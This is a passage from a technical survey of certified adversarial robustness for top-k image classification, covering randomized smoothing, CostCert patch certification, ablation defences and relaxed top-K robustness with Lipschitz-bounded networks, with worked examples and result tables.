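A label *l* drops out of the top *k* only if at least *k* other labels overtake it on the same perturbed input. Let *q*₁ ≤ *q*₂ ≤ … ≤ *q_k* be the *k* highest probabilities among the labels other than *l*. One way to certify *l* is to show that it stays ahead of the label with probability *q*₁. Labels outside this group of *k* are even less probable, so at most *k* − 1 labels could then be ahead of *l*. The top-1 formula with *q*₁ in place of *p_B* therefore gives a valid radius.

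This radius can be too small, because the comparison ignores the other *k* − 1 rivals. A rival gains the most probability if its noisy copies all lie at the far end of the cloud, in the direction of the attack. Each noisy copy has only one label, so the rivals' copies can't all lie there. Jia and colleagues therefore bound groups of rivals together. Let *Q_t* = *q*₁ + … + *q_t* be the total probability of the *t* weakest of the *k* rivals. After a perturbation of length *r*, their total is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*Q_t*) + *r*/σ). The lowest of *t* numbers can't exceed their average, so at least one of these rivals has at most 1/*t* of that bound. If *l* is certain to have a higher probability than this, at least one of the *k* rivals ranks below it and *l* remains in the top *k*.

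This argument works for any *t* from 1 to *k*, and only one of them has to succeed. The certified radius is therefore the value of *r* that solves

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p_l*) − *r*/σ) = the minimum over *t* = 1, …, *k* of Φ(Φ⁻¹(*Q_t*) + *r*/σ) / *t*.

The left side falls as *r* grows and the right side rises, so there is exactly one solution. It equals the largest of the *k* radii found by solving the equation for each *t* separately. For *k* = 1, it reduces to the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

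Suppose that three labels have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, and that the other labels share the remaining 0.05. The first label is slightly ahead of the second, so its top-1 radius is 0.066σ. Its top-2 radius depends on two rivals, with *q*₁ = 0.20 and *q*₂ = 0.35. The equation gives 0.294σ for *t* = 1 and about 0.22σ for *t* = 2, where the rivals' total is 0.55. The top-2 radius is the larger of these values, 0.294σ, which is more than four times the top-1 radius.

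In that example, the weakest rival alone determines the radius. Bounding the sum of the rivals' probabilities helps when the rivals are about equally strong. If the first label has probability 0.40 and two rivals have 0.30 each, comparing it with one rival gives a top-2 radius of 0.136σ, while bounding the two together gives 0.177σ. A perturbation of length 0.15σ could let either rival overtake the first label, but not both at once.

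Jia and colleagues prove that their radius is tight in the same sense as the top-1 radius. Their proof assumes that the lower bound on *p_l* and the upper bounds on the *k* strongest rivals add up to at most 1, and that adding the upper bounds on all the remaining labels brings the total to at least 1. Exact probabilities always satisfy both conditions, but estimated bounds may not.

### Estimating the probabilities

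Nobody can compute the *p_i* of a neural network exactly, so Jia and colleagues estimate them by running the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They need a lower bound on *p_l* and upper bounds on the probabilities of the competing labels that all hold at once with probability at least 0.999.

For a single label, they use the Clopper-Pearson method. It calculates an interval for an unknown probability directly from the binomial distribution, without a normal approximation, so the true confidence is never below the stated one. To cover all labels at once, they add the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the labels. With 1,000 classes and a permitted error of 0.001, each interval may fail with probability at most one in a million. They rejected two established methods for simultaneous intervals. One requires an expected count of at least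 five for every label, but many ImageNet labels almost never appear among the noisy copies. The other reaches its stated confidence only approximately.

They also tried a simpler method that estimates only *p_l* and uses the fact that all the rivals together have at most 1 − *p_l*. In this case the equation has an explicit solution,

*R* = σ × (Φ⁻¹(*p_l*) + Φ⁻¹(*k*/(*k* + 1))),

which is positive whenever *p_l* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). A label with a probability of 0.30 thus has a top-5 radius of 0.44σ, whatever the other labels do, because five rivals can't all have 0.30 when only 0.70 is left. The simpler method has no radius to offer for the top 1 at this probability. In the experiments it gave better results at large radii, where *p_l* is high and 1 − *p_l* is already a good bound on any rival. The simultaneous intervals were better at small radii. The tightness theorem does not apply to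 the simpler method for *k* above 1, since each rival's upper bound is 1 − *p_l* and the bounds add up to more than 1.

The equation has no general closed-form solution, so Jia and colleagues solve it by binary search for each *t*. They repeatedly halve an interval that contains the solution until it is narrower than 0.00001, then take its lower end so that rounding never makes the radius too large. If none of the *k* searches yields a positive radius, the procedure abstains.

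The guarantee applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which uses exact probabilities. A deployed system has to estimate the top-*k* set from samples, including on inputs that an attacker has altered. The prediction procedure of Jia and colleagues returns a wrong set with probability at most 0.001, but it may also return nothing. It sorts the labels by their counts and tests whether each of the first *k* is clearly ahead of the next. If the first and second labels are almost tied, it abstains, even when only the top-3 set matters and both labels are far ahead of the fourth. The user may therefore see no list even when the right label is certified.

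### What the experiments measured

Jia and colleagues computed the certified radius of the true label for each test image, using classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained, with σ = 0.5. Certified top-*k* accuracy at a given radius is the share of images whose true label has a certified radius at least that large. The results at a radius of 0.5 were as follows.

| Dataset | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 |
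|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 46.6% | – | 57.8% | 62.8% |

The ImageNet result for *k* = 1 is slightly below the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported, although the formula is the same. The difference probably comes from the noise level, since they found that σ = 0.25 was best for this radius.

The gain from a longer list means more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A classifier that ignored its input and always returned the same three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes would reach 30% for *k* = 3 at every radius, because each class makes up a tenth of the test images. Always returning the same five of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would reach only 0.5%. The extra 16 points on ImageNet between *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 therefore come almost entirely from images that the classifier identifies roughly but not exactly. Jia and colleagues also report that, as the radius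 grows, the differences between the values of *k* stay about the same on ImageNet but shrink on CIFAR-10.

### The right label is unknown in deployment

Leino and Fredrikson object that this evaluation certifies the true label, which a deployed system doesn't know. A researcher can compute the true label's radius because the test set is labeled, but the online shop has only the customer's photograph. The shop can't use the predicted label instead, since any label on the list might be the right one.

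They consider the obvious fix of computing the radius for each of the *k* labels on the list and taking the smallest. Within that radius, all *k* labels stay on the list, including the right one if it was there to begin with. But if none of the *k* labels can leave, no other label can enter, so the property becomes top-*k* set invariance, which is not a relaxation of local robustness.

With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20 as before, the first label has a top-2 radius of 0.294σ and the second has 0.228σ, so the top-2 set is certified up to 0.228σ. This is still far larger than the top-1 radius of 0.066σ. If the probabilities are instead 0.80, 0.08 and 0.07, the classifier is confident, and the first label has a top-1 radius of 1.12σ. But the second and third labels are nearly tied for second place, so the top-2 set is certified only up to 0.035σ. A system that required set invariance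 would reject this image at almost any useful radius because two labels that are probably both wrong have similar probabilities.

Despite this objection, the published percentages fairly measure how often the right label would stay in the top *k* under attack on images like those in the test set. But they don't provide a check that a system can run on a new image and report to its user. For a single image, each of the *k* radii gives only a conditional guarantee, "if this label is the right one, it stays on the list up to this distance". Leino and Fredrikson respond with a different property, relaxed top-K robustness, in which the size of the certified set can vary between inputs.

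### Attackers who control a patch

A Euclidean ball describes some attacks poorly. A sticker on an object, for example, changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone. If changing one pixel by the full range has length 1, changing a square of 32 by 32 pixels that way has length 32, which is 64 times the radius in the experiments above. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) give examples from Chinese shopping sites, where earlier researchers had used a printed patch to push the right product down to second place or out of the top two. They also mention apps that identify medicinal herbs from photographs, where a toxic plant might move to the top.

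The usual defence against patches is again a vote, but it hides parts of the image instead of adding noise. In Zhou and colleagues' version, each copy of the image shows only a vertical band 19 pixels wide. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 such bands, one for each starting column, with the last ones wrapping around the edge. The base classifier labels each band, and the defence ranks the labels by their number of votes. A patch can affect only the bands it touches. Wherever it is placed, a patch 32 pixels wide touches 50 bands, so the attacker cannot change the other 174 votes. The defence uses no random sampling, so its certificate is a proof with no probability of error.

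For a given position of the patch, let *a_i* be the number of votes for label *i* from untouched bands, and let Δ be the number of bands that the patch touches. In the worst case, the right label *y* keeps only its *a_y* untouched votes, while another label *i* receives all Δ touched votes and reaches *a_i* + Δ. PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet, the two earlier defences that could certify top-*k* lists at this scale, count the labels *i* for which *a_i* + Δ is at least *a_y*. If there are fewer than *k* such labels at every position, *y* must stay in the top *k*.

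This condition is sound but loose, because it gives the same Δ votes to every rival separately. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with an image of a panda that gets 9 votes for panda, 4 for dog and 4 for cat. The patch touches three bands that had voted for panda, which leaves panda with 6 safe votes. Dog or cat could reach 7 with the three touched votes. The older condition therefore allows for panda falling to third place, even though that would take six votes and the attacker has only three. On ImageNet, under the same reasoning, the attacker is in effect given 999 times the votes that the patch controls.

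Checking every way of distributing the votes would avoid the error, but the number of combinations is astronomical with 50 votes and 999 rivals.

### Counting the attacker's votes once

CostCert, the method of Zhou and colleagues, replaces the separate comparisons with a count of the additional votes an attacker needs in total. To push *y* out of the top *k*, the attacker has to bring *k* other labels up to at least *a_y* votes, with ties counting against *y*. This takes the fewest additional votes if the attacker chooses the *k* rivals that already have the most untouched votes. Each rival needs *a_y* − *a_i* more votes, or none if it is already level or ahead. If the total for these *k* rivals exceeds Δ for every position of the patch, *y* stays in the top *k*. Zhou and colleagues set Δ to the largest number of bands that any patch of the given size can touch.

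In the panda example, dog and cat each need two more votes to tie with panda. The attacker would need four votes to bring both level but has only three, so panda is certain to stay in the top 2. It isn't certain to stay first, because two votes are enough to bring one rival level. The calculation only requires sorting the untouched votes for each position of the patch, and Zhou and colleagues report analysing the whole ImageNet validation set in 1,048 seconds.

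The idea is the same as in the top-*k* theorem for smoothing, where a noisy copy that counts toward one rival can't count toward another. In both settings it makes no difference for *k* = 1, because the attacker can give everything they control to a single rival. The experiments confirm this. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 32×32-pixel patch, about 2% of the image.

| Method | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 |
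|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate comparisons | 41.0% | 47.2% | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| PatchGuard (with masking) | 43.5% | 52.5% | 57.1% | 60.0% | 62.2% |
| CostCert | 41.0% | 52.8% | 59.4% | 63.6% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy of CostCert without an attack | 70.3% | 80.2% | 84.2% | 86.3% | 87.7% |

The "Separate comparisons" row applies the condition on *a_i* + Δ to the same votes as CostCert, so the difference between the two rows, 14 points at *k* = 5, is entirely due to CostCert's better count. Zhou and colleagues prove that CostCert certifies every image that the separate comparisons certify.

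PatchGuard also discards some suspicious votes before it counts the rest, a step known as masking, which is why it leads at *k* = 1. Masking lowers accuracy on images without a patch, 68.9% against 70.3% at *k* = 1, and the gap widens with the size of the patch. It also depends on choosing a suitable patch size in advance, which Zhou and colleagues describe as difficult. They suggest combining masking with their own count but haven't tested the combination.

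Code for PatchGuard's top-*k* analysis had not been released, so Zhou and colleagues wrote their own version with a newer base network. Their version does not seem to have put PatchGuard at a disadvantage, since it certified 62.2% at *k* = 5, compared with 52.9% in the original paper.

For large patches the old condition fails completely. A patch 96 pixels wide touches 114 of the 224 bands. Suppose all 224 bands vote for the right label. The right label keeps the 110 votes the patch doesn't touch, but when each rival is compared separately, any of the other 999 labels could reach 114, so the only list guaranteed to contain the right label is the list of all 1,000 classes. CostCert finds that the attacker, who controls 114 votes, needs 110 to raise one rival to the right label's total and 220 to raise two. The right label is therefore certain to stay in the top 2. Zhou and colleagues found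 2,365 ImageNet images with such a unanimous vote, and CostCert certified all of them for *k* = 2. At this patch size, for lists of five and of ten labels, PatchGuard's certified accuracy was zero on each of their three datasets, while CostCert's was between 29.9% and 57.3%.

Some of these certificates are of limited use. For a photograph of a marmot, CostCert guarantees that the true label ranks first against a patch 16 pixels wide, in the top 4 at 48 pixels and in the top 11 at 80 pixels. A top-11 guarantee can be useful to a shopper scrolling through products, but it is little help with the German traffic signs that make up one of the other two datasets, because a car has to act on a single reading of a sign. The experiments also assume one square patch per image. Leino and Fredrikson's objection applies to CostCert as much as to smoothing, because CostCert certifies the true label.

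### Scattered pixels and several right labels

An ℓ₀ attack, which falls between the Euclidean ball and the patch, can completely change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. It is named after the distance that counts how many coordinates differ. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes the leading defence of this kind, randomized ablation. It classifies as many as 100,000 copies of the image, each with all but a random selection of pixels masked, and takes a vote. In 2022 Jia and several of his earlier co-authors improved the certificate for this defence and extended it to top-*k* lists. Like the Gaussian version, the certificate is a statistical guarantee.

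Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid the sampling by dividing the pixels among several models, each of which uses only its own share for both training and prediction. A changed pixel can then affect only one vote. Their certificate is deterministic, also covers changes to the training data, and extends to top-*k* lists.

Any ℓ₀ certificate also protects against patches that contain no more than the certified number of pixels, but in practice such patches are tiny. For single-label predictions on CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd report a median certificate of 13 pixels for their method and 10 for the best earlier one. A patch that covers 1% of an ImageNet picture has more than 500 pixels. Methods designed for patches can handle ones this large because they rely on the altered pixels being next to each other.

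Label retention also assumes a single right label, but a photograph may show both a dog and a bicycle. Zhou and colleagues propose running CostCert once for each true label and certifying the image if all of them are guaranteed to stay in the top *k*. They leave the formal treatment to future work, but the step is sound, because labels that each stay in the top *k* under every attack also stay there together. A weaker requirement, such as keeping at least one of the two labels, can't always be proved one label at a time. One attack might remove the dog and another the bicycle, so neither label would pass on its own, even if no single attack could remove both. To prove the weaker requirement in such cases, a method has to consider how hard it would be for an attacker to displace both labels with the same patch.

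## Certifying a set of labels without knowing the right one

A deployed system can certify top-*k* set invariance without knowing the true label, but this property can be harder to satisfy than local robustness. Leino and Fredrikson therefore let the size of the certified set vary with the input.

### Why a longer list can be harder to certify

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the scores rose 6.0, tulip 3.0, poppy 2.9 and plate 0.5, and that no class's lead over another can shrink by more than 1 within the perturbation ball. Rose leads by 3.0, so it stays first and the classifier is locally robust. Tulip leads poppy by only 0.1, so poppy may take second place, and {rose, tulip} can't be certified as the top-2 set. Poppy leads plate by 2.4, so {rose, tulip, poppy} can be certified as the top-3 set.

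Certification depends on a wide gap in the scores immediately after position *k*. Fixing *k* = 2 in advance means rejecting this photograph, even though the gap after the first label is wide and the gap after the third is almost as wide.

*Relaxed top-K robustness* requires the top-*k* set to stay the same throughout the ball for at least one *k* between 1 and a chosen maximum *K*, so *k* doesn't have to be chosen in advance. With *K* = 1, this is local robustness. A larger *K* only allows more values of *k*, so every locally robust input satisfies the property for every *K*.

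### Does the size of the set depend on the perturbed input?

Write *Top_k*(*x*) for the top-*k* set on input *x*. The definition that Leino and Fredrikson print reads

for every *x* in the ball there is a *k* ≤ *K* such that *Top_k*(*x*) = *Top_k*(*x₀*).

In this order, *k* may change with *x*. Their explanation in words, that an input must be top-*k* robust for some *k* up to *K*, describes a stronger condition:

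there is a *k* ≤ *K* such that *Top_k*(*x*) = *Top_k*(*x₀*) for every *x* in the ball.

The two differ, for example, when *K* = 2 and the classifier ranks its classes 1-2-3 at the reference input, 2-1-3 at a second input in the ball and 1-3-2 at a third. At the second input, the top-1 set has changed but the top-2 set is still {1, 2}, so only *k* = 2 works. At the third, the top-2 set has changed but the top-1 set is still {1}, so only *k* = 1 works. The printed definition is satisfied even though no single *k* works at both inputs.

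A classifier with one input number *t* produces these rankings if its scores are 1 for class 1, 0.5 + *t* for class 2 and 0 for class 3. Within a radius of 1 around *t* = 0, class 2 ranks above class 1 when *t* exceeds 0.5 and below class 3 when *t* is less than −0.5. In between, the ranking is 1-2-3.

Under both versions, the predicted label stays inside the top-*K* set of the reference input. The highest-scoring class at any *x* belongs to *Top_k*(*x*) for every *k*. For the *k* that works at this *x*, *Top_k*(*x*) equals *Top_k*(*x₀*), which is a subset of *Top_K*(*x₀*). The predicted label can also stay inside the top-*K* set when neither version holds. If the ball also contained an input with the ranking 2-3-1, the prediction there would still be in {1, 2}, but neither the top-1 set nor the top-2 set would match the reference.

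The difference matters to a user who receives a photograph that an attacker may already have altered. If the system certifies {castle, house} around the altered photograph with one fixed *k*, the original had the same top-2 set, provided it lies within the radius. The printed definition would guarantee only that the two photographs agree on some top-*k* set, without identifying which, so the user could be sure only that the original prediction is in the full top-*K* set.

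Leino and Fredrikson prove the stronger version by finding one *k* and showing that it works for the whole ball, which also implies the printed definition. Their accuracy measure also assumes a fixed *k*. The results below therefore concern the stronger property, and "relaxed top-*K* robustness" refers to it from here on.

### Restricting which classes may share a set

Relaxed top-*K* robustness accepts any combination of classes, even unrelated ones such as rose and motorcycle. *Affinity robustness* also requires the stable set to lie inside one of the affinity sets the designer has listed. Local robustness still implies affinity robustness, as long as every class appears in at least one affinity set. Affinity sets can overlap, as in the aircraft advisory rule that allows one step to the left or right, or be disjoint, as with the CIFAR-100 superclasses.

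The printed definition lets both *k* and the affinity set vary with *x*, but affinity robustness still implies group containment for a single group. Let *k̂* be the largest *k* required for any input in the ball, and let *S* be an affinity set that contains *Top_k̂*(*x₀*). The top-*k* sets of the reference input are nested, so *S* also contains the smaller ones. For any *x* in the ball, the highest-scoring class belongs to *Top_k*(*x*), which equals *Top_k*(*x₀*) for some *k* ≤ *k̂* and therefore lies inside *S*. A class outside *S* can't tie for first place, because it would then belong to *Top_k*(*x*) too, so the prediction is always in *S*.

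The converse fails in the three-class example from the first section, with scores *a* = *t*, *b* = −*t* and *c* = −0.2, where the prediction never leaves {*a*, *b*}. Take {*a*, *b*} and {*c*} as the affinity sets. The ranking is *a*, *b*, *c* at the reference input *t* = 0.1 and *b*, *c*, *a* at *t* = −0.5. The top-1 and top-2 sets both differ between these inputs, and the top-3 set contains all three classes, so it fits in neither affinity set. With a fixed *k*, affinity robustness holds only for radii below 0.1. The printed definition extends this to 0.3, because it can use *k* = 2 to the left of the reference input and *k* = 1 to the right.

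Affinity robustness is easier to check than containment because a tool can prove each comparison separately. But an input fails it if the top label switches between members of the group and the one that loses first place falls below a label outside the group.

### A network with a built-in limit on its scores

Certifying either property requires a bound on how much the scores can change within the ball. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a Lipschitz bound, a number *L* such that moving the input by a distance *d* changes the output by at most *L* × *d*. Multiplying the bounds of the layers gives a bound for the whole network. For example, if one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most a factor of 3, together they stretch them by at most a factor of 6. The bound for a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix,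 and the bound for a ReLU is 1 because it never increases distances.

A single bound for all inputs needs to be computed only once, after training, and can then be used for every photograph. On ordinary networks, however, the bound is too large to be useful. Leino and colleagues calculated a bound of more than ten million for a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network. They therefore train the network to keep the bound small while it learns to classify, which reduced it to 15.8. They also prove that for any finite set of points that a network can certify with separate local bounds, some other network makes the same predictions and certifies the same points with a single global bound. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find that network, or that multiplying the layers' factors will give a tight estimate of its bound.

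Training uses an extra output for rejection, whose score is the highest that any rival class could reach relative to the predicted class within the ball. If this exceeds the predicted class's score, the network rejects the input. A standard loss function can then treat rejection as a class that is never correct, so it penalises both wrong predictions and correct ones that the network can't certify. The result is called a GloRo network, short for "globally robust".

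The property is called relational because it concerns pairs of inputs. Whenever two inputs are within ε of each other, the network gives them the same label or rejects at least one. If the network never rejected anything, a chain of small steps could connect any two inputs and force them all to have the same label, so the network needs a strip of rejected inputs between classes. The relaxed versions don't require this strip between classes that are allowed to share a set. Leino and Fredrikson illustrate this with points in a plane, where some classes overlap. A standard GloRo network has to reject some of the points in the overlap, while one trained for relaxed top-2 robustness can label them all as accurately as an ordinary network.

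### Calculating the certificate

Let *L_ji* be a Lipschitz bound on the difference *s_j* − *s_i*. Within a ball of radius ε, the lead of class *j* over class *i* can shrink by at most ε*L_ji*. This amount is the allowance for the pair. For each *k* up to *K*, Leino and Fredrikson compute the smallest lead that remains:

*m_k* = the minimum, over *j* in *Top_k*(*x₀*) and *i* outside it, of *s_j*(*x₀*) − *s_i*(*x₀*) − ε*L_ji*.

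If *m_k* is positive, every member of the set scores higher than every outsider at every input in the ball, so the set can't change. The same *k* works at all these inputs, which is how the proof establishes the stronger version of the property. Only one *m_k* has to be positive, so the overall margin *m* is the largest of *m*₁, …, *m_K*. For affinity robustness, the maximum includes only those *k* whose top-*k* set is contained in an affinity set. The score for rejection is the highest class score minus *m*, so it exceeds every class score exactly when *m* is negative.

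Bounding the difference between two scores directly gives a tighter bound than bounding each score separately. Separate bounds must allow for the leading class's score falling as fast as it can while its rival's rises as fast as it can, even if no single change to the input does both. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks of this kind, gives the general result for Euclidean distance. If the whole vector of scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a lead can shrink by at most √2 × ε, whereas separate bounds give 2ε.

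In an invented example, a photograph has the scores castle 6.0, house 5.4, streetcar 4.6 and bus 2.9, and all other classes score lower. The radius is 0.1 and every *L_ji* is 10, so each allowance is 1. When all allowances are equal, the smallest lead is always between the lowest-scoring class inside the set and the highest-scoring class outside it.

| *k* | Top-*k* set | Smallest lead | Margin *m_k* |
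|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | castle | 6.0 − 5.4 = 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | castle, house | 5.4 − 4.6 = 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | castle, house, streetcar | 4.6 − 2.9 = 1.7 | 0.7 |

A check for local robustness uses only the first row, so the rejection score is 6.0 + 0.4 = 6.4. This is higher than castle's score, so the system returns no label. Relaxed top-3 robustness uses the largest margin of the three rows, 0.7, which gives a rejection score of 5.3, and the system certifies the set of all three classes. The superclass rule uses only the first two rows, because CIFAR-100 groups castles and houses with bridges, roads and skyscrapers but puts streetcars among the vehicles. The larger margin in those two rows is −0.2, so the rejection score is 6.2 and the system again returns no label.

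Halving the radius reduces each allowance to 0.5, and the margins become 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2, so all three sets are certified. The system could report only castle, or the larger sets as well, depending on what the user needs.

With 100 classes and *K* = 5, the calculation compares 1,445 pairs of scores but needs only one pass through the network. Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for ordinary local robustness in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours. Smoothing could also certify relaxed top-*K* robustness by checking the radius of each label in each set. Leino and Fredrikson estimate that a simple version would need on the order of *K*² runs of the procedure by Jia and colleagues and take about a minute per image.

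### When the bound itself is too low

The certificate is valid only if *L_ji* is an upper bound. Leino and Fredrikson estimate the spectral norms with the power method, which repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. Brau and colleagues point out that this method approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, the estimated norm is too small and the certified radius is too large. Two steps per batch are enough during training, because a temporary error there is harmless. For the evaluation, Leino and Fredrikson ran the method until it converged.

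Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier implementations could be exploited to give false certificates. In one demonstration, as Brau and colleagues describe it, the reference implementation of GloRo reported that a model was robust at a radius of 1.58 on 98.42% of the test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although many adversarial examples lay within that distance. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that certifies ordinary robustness, and formally proved its code correct.

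The relaxed certificates use the same kind of bound, so they have the same weakness. The 2021 percentages may still be correct, because the demonstration exploits flaws on purpose and a converged estimate should be very close to the true norm. But an engineer who relies on the guarantee should use a method that overestimates the norm if it errs, such as Gram iteration, which Brau and colleagues recommend for this reason.

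### Results on three image collections

Leino and Fredrikson trained a separate network for each property. They count an image as correct if the largest set the network certifies for it contains the true label, so the evaluation uses the true label but the certificate doesn't. All results are for a Euclidean radius of 0.141, or 36/255. They are averages over ten training runs, except for the standard Tiny-ImageNet result, which comes from the original GloRo paper. The last column is 100% minus the other two, which gives the share of images for which the network certified a set that didn't contain the true label.

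| Dataset and property | Certified accuracy | Rejected | Certified but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, local robustness | 28.1% | 64.0% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100, relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-100, superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% | 7.8% |
| EuroSAT, local robustness | 74.9% | 20.4% | 4.7% |
| EuroSAT, relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| EuroSAT, highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% | 3.2% |
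| EuroSAT, highway, river and crops | 81.9% | 15.1% | 3.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, local robustness | 22.4% | 63.9% | 13.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the relaxed top-5 network still rejects more than half of the images. Without any certificate, its five highest-scoring labels include the right one for 70.6% of images, while the standard network's top label is right for 47.3%. The longer list therefore adds 23 points to ordinary accuracy but only 8 points to certified accuracy. The right label is in the top five much more often than there is a wide gap in scores after one of the first five positions.

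On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the relaxed network rejects far fewer images than the standard one, but most of the additional certificates are for sets without the true label. The share of all images certified incorrectly doubled, even though a set may contain up to five classes. Only half of the relaxed network's certified sets include the true label, compared with 62% of the standard network's certified labels that are correct.

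The training method may be partly responsible. For this network, Leino and Fredrikson used a loss function with two terms. One rewards correct predictions, and the other penalises the network when the rejection output competes with its prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. They raised the weight of the second term to 10 for Tiny-ImageNet, but only to 1.2 for CIFAR-100. A high weight encourages confident predictions, even when they are wrong.

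EuroSAT contains satellite images of 64 by 64 pixels, each with one of ten labels such as "highway", "river", "pasture" or "residential buildings". EuroSAT has the largest gain, partly because three labels are almost a third of the classes, but also because a single label can fit an image poorly, since a highway may cross a river or run through a field. The standard network rejected 39% of the test images labelled "highway", and the relaxed top-3 network certified 72% of those. For a road through farmland, the certified set often contained "highway" and "annual crop".

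Leino and Fredrikson used such cases to design two narrower rules. The first allows any class to share a set with "highway" and "river", and the second also allows the two types of crops to share a set. The second rule recovers 7 of the 16 points that separate local robustness from relaxed top-3 robustness, so a few plausible confusions account for almost half of the gain. However, the researchers seem to have chosen these rules after looking at the test images that the standard network rejected, so the rules might do slightly worse on new images.

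### Which classes end up together

The relaxed top-5 network for CIFAR-100 received no information about superclasses, but Leino and Fredrikson found that for 78% of the inputs it certified, all the labels in the certified set belonged to one superclass. Two randomly chosen classes share a superclass only 4% of the time, so the network has evidently learned which classes resemble each other. But the 78% seems to include sets with a single label, which always lie within one superclass. The share must be lower among sets of two or more classes, and the published results don't state it.

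In a random sample in the supplement, many of the sets are sensible, such as "maple tree, oak tree, willow tree" or "crab, lobster". Others pair a skyscraper with a dolphin, a crab with a motorcycle and a keyboard with a snake. The true label is in the set for each of these images, so they all count towards the certified accuracy of 36.0%. A user who searches for a crab can ignore a motorcycle that appears next to it, but an automatic system that acts on either label can't ignore the mistake.

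The superclass rule excludes these pairs, but it also excludes some harmless ones. Several sets in the sample contain both "bus" and "streetcar", which belong to different superclasses because CIFAR-100 divides its vehicles into two groups. How well affinity robustness reflects how harmful errors actually are depends on who chose the groups and why.

### Looser criterion or better training?

Some of the improvement comes from accepting answers that the standard criterion rejects. Leino and Fredrikson argue that the relaxed objective also helps the network learn better boundaries between classes. The most direct test would be to apply the relaxed criterion to the standard network, which was trained without the relaxed objective, and see how much of the gain remains. They don't report this comparison, but other figures allow a partial answer.

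The relaxed top-5 network certified for a single label 5% of the CIFAR-100 images that the standard network rejected, or about 3% of the whole test set. A looser criterion can't explain these cases, because both networks use the same criterion for a single label. But the figure leaves out images that the standard network certified for a single label and the relaxed one did not, and two networks with the same objective would also give different results on some images.

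The 78% figure suggests that the losses were larger than the gains. A single label always fits into a superclass, so if the 78% counts all images with at least one certified set inside a superclass, the relaxed network certified a single label for at most 78% of the 43.8% of images it didn't reject, or 34.2% of all images. The standard network certified one for 36.0%. This inference fails if Leino and Fredrikson looked only at the largest certified set for each image. But they also use the 78% to estimate how many images the relaxed network would reject under the superclass rule, and that estimate is correct only under the first interpretation.

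Their estimate is better evidence for the value of training. Under the superclass rule, the relaxed top-5 network would lose 22% of its certificates, raising its rejection rate from 56.2% to about 65.8%. The network trained for the superclass rule rejects 59.9%. Both figures use the same rule, so the difference of about 6 points is due to training. This shows that a network does better under the rule it was trained for, but not that training for a looser rule improves robustness in general. The relaxed network's 65.8% is even slightly worse than the 64.0% that the standard network rejects under a stricter rule.

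Another comparison suggests that most of the gain comes from the criterion. Leino and Fredrikson trained a network for relaxed top-10 robustness on CIFAR-100 and reached a certified accuracy of about 55%. The best standard result at the time on CIFAR-10, which has similar images but a tenth as many classes, was about 58%. Allowing ten answers out of 100 was thus about as hard as requiring one out of ten. They explain that it was slightly harder because the network can certify only a smaller set of labels for some images, and that set must still include the right one.

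Even if the criterion explains most of the gain, the training method still has a practical advantage. Relaxed top-*K* robustness allows several values of *k*, and it is hard to decide in advance which one the network should aim for on a given image. The rejection score depends on the largest margin, so training automatically rewards the *k* closest to success. Leino and Fredrikson therefore expect their approach to be easier to extend than methods that pass a whole ball through the network, which would need several passes and a new loss function.

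### The 2021 figures beside those of 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy under plain local robustness has since overtaken the relaxed results. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares the leading networks with deterministic certificates on CIFAR-100 at the same radius of 36/255. BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025) reached 40.2%, or 49.1% with additional training images from a generative model. LipNeXt reached 44.1% without generated images and 55.2% with them. All four figures are for a single correct label, and all are higher than the 36.0% that Leino and Fredrikson obtained when allowing up to five labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt reached 35.0% without generated images, compared with 27.7% for relaxed top-5 robustness in 2021.

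Much of this progress comes from the design and size of the networks. Leino and Fredrikson used a small network for CIFAR-100, with two convolutional blocks and two dense hidden layers of 256 units. The version of LipNeXt that reached 44.1% has 256 million parameters. With generated images, the same version reached 51.2%, and one twice its size reached 55.2%. LipNeXt also controls the Lipschitz constant differently, using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve all distances. Hu and colleagues update these matrices so that they stay orthogonal during training. The network combines neighbouring regions by shifting parts of the image representation by one position, instead of using convolutions, which take a lot of computation to constrain.

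The relaxed properties are still useful because they could also be applied to the newer networks, where the calculation would be even simpler. In a network whose scores have an overall Lipschitz constant of 1, every allowance is √2 × ε, which is 0.20 at this radius. An input is then certified for relaxed top-*K* robustness if any of the first *K* gaps between consecutive scores is larger than 0.20. Anyone with a trained LipNeXt model could compute this from its scores on the test images, without retraining it.

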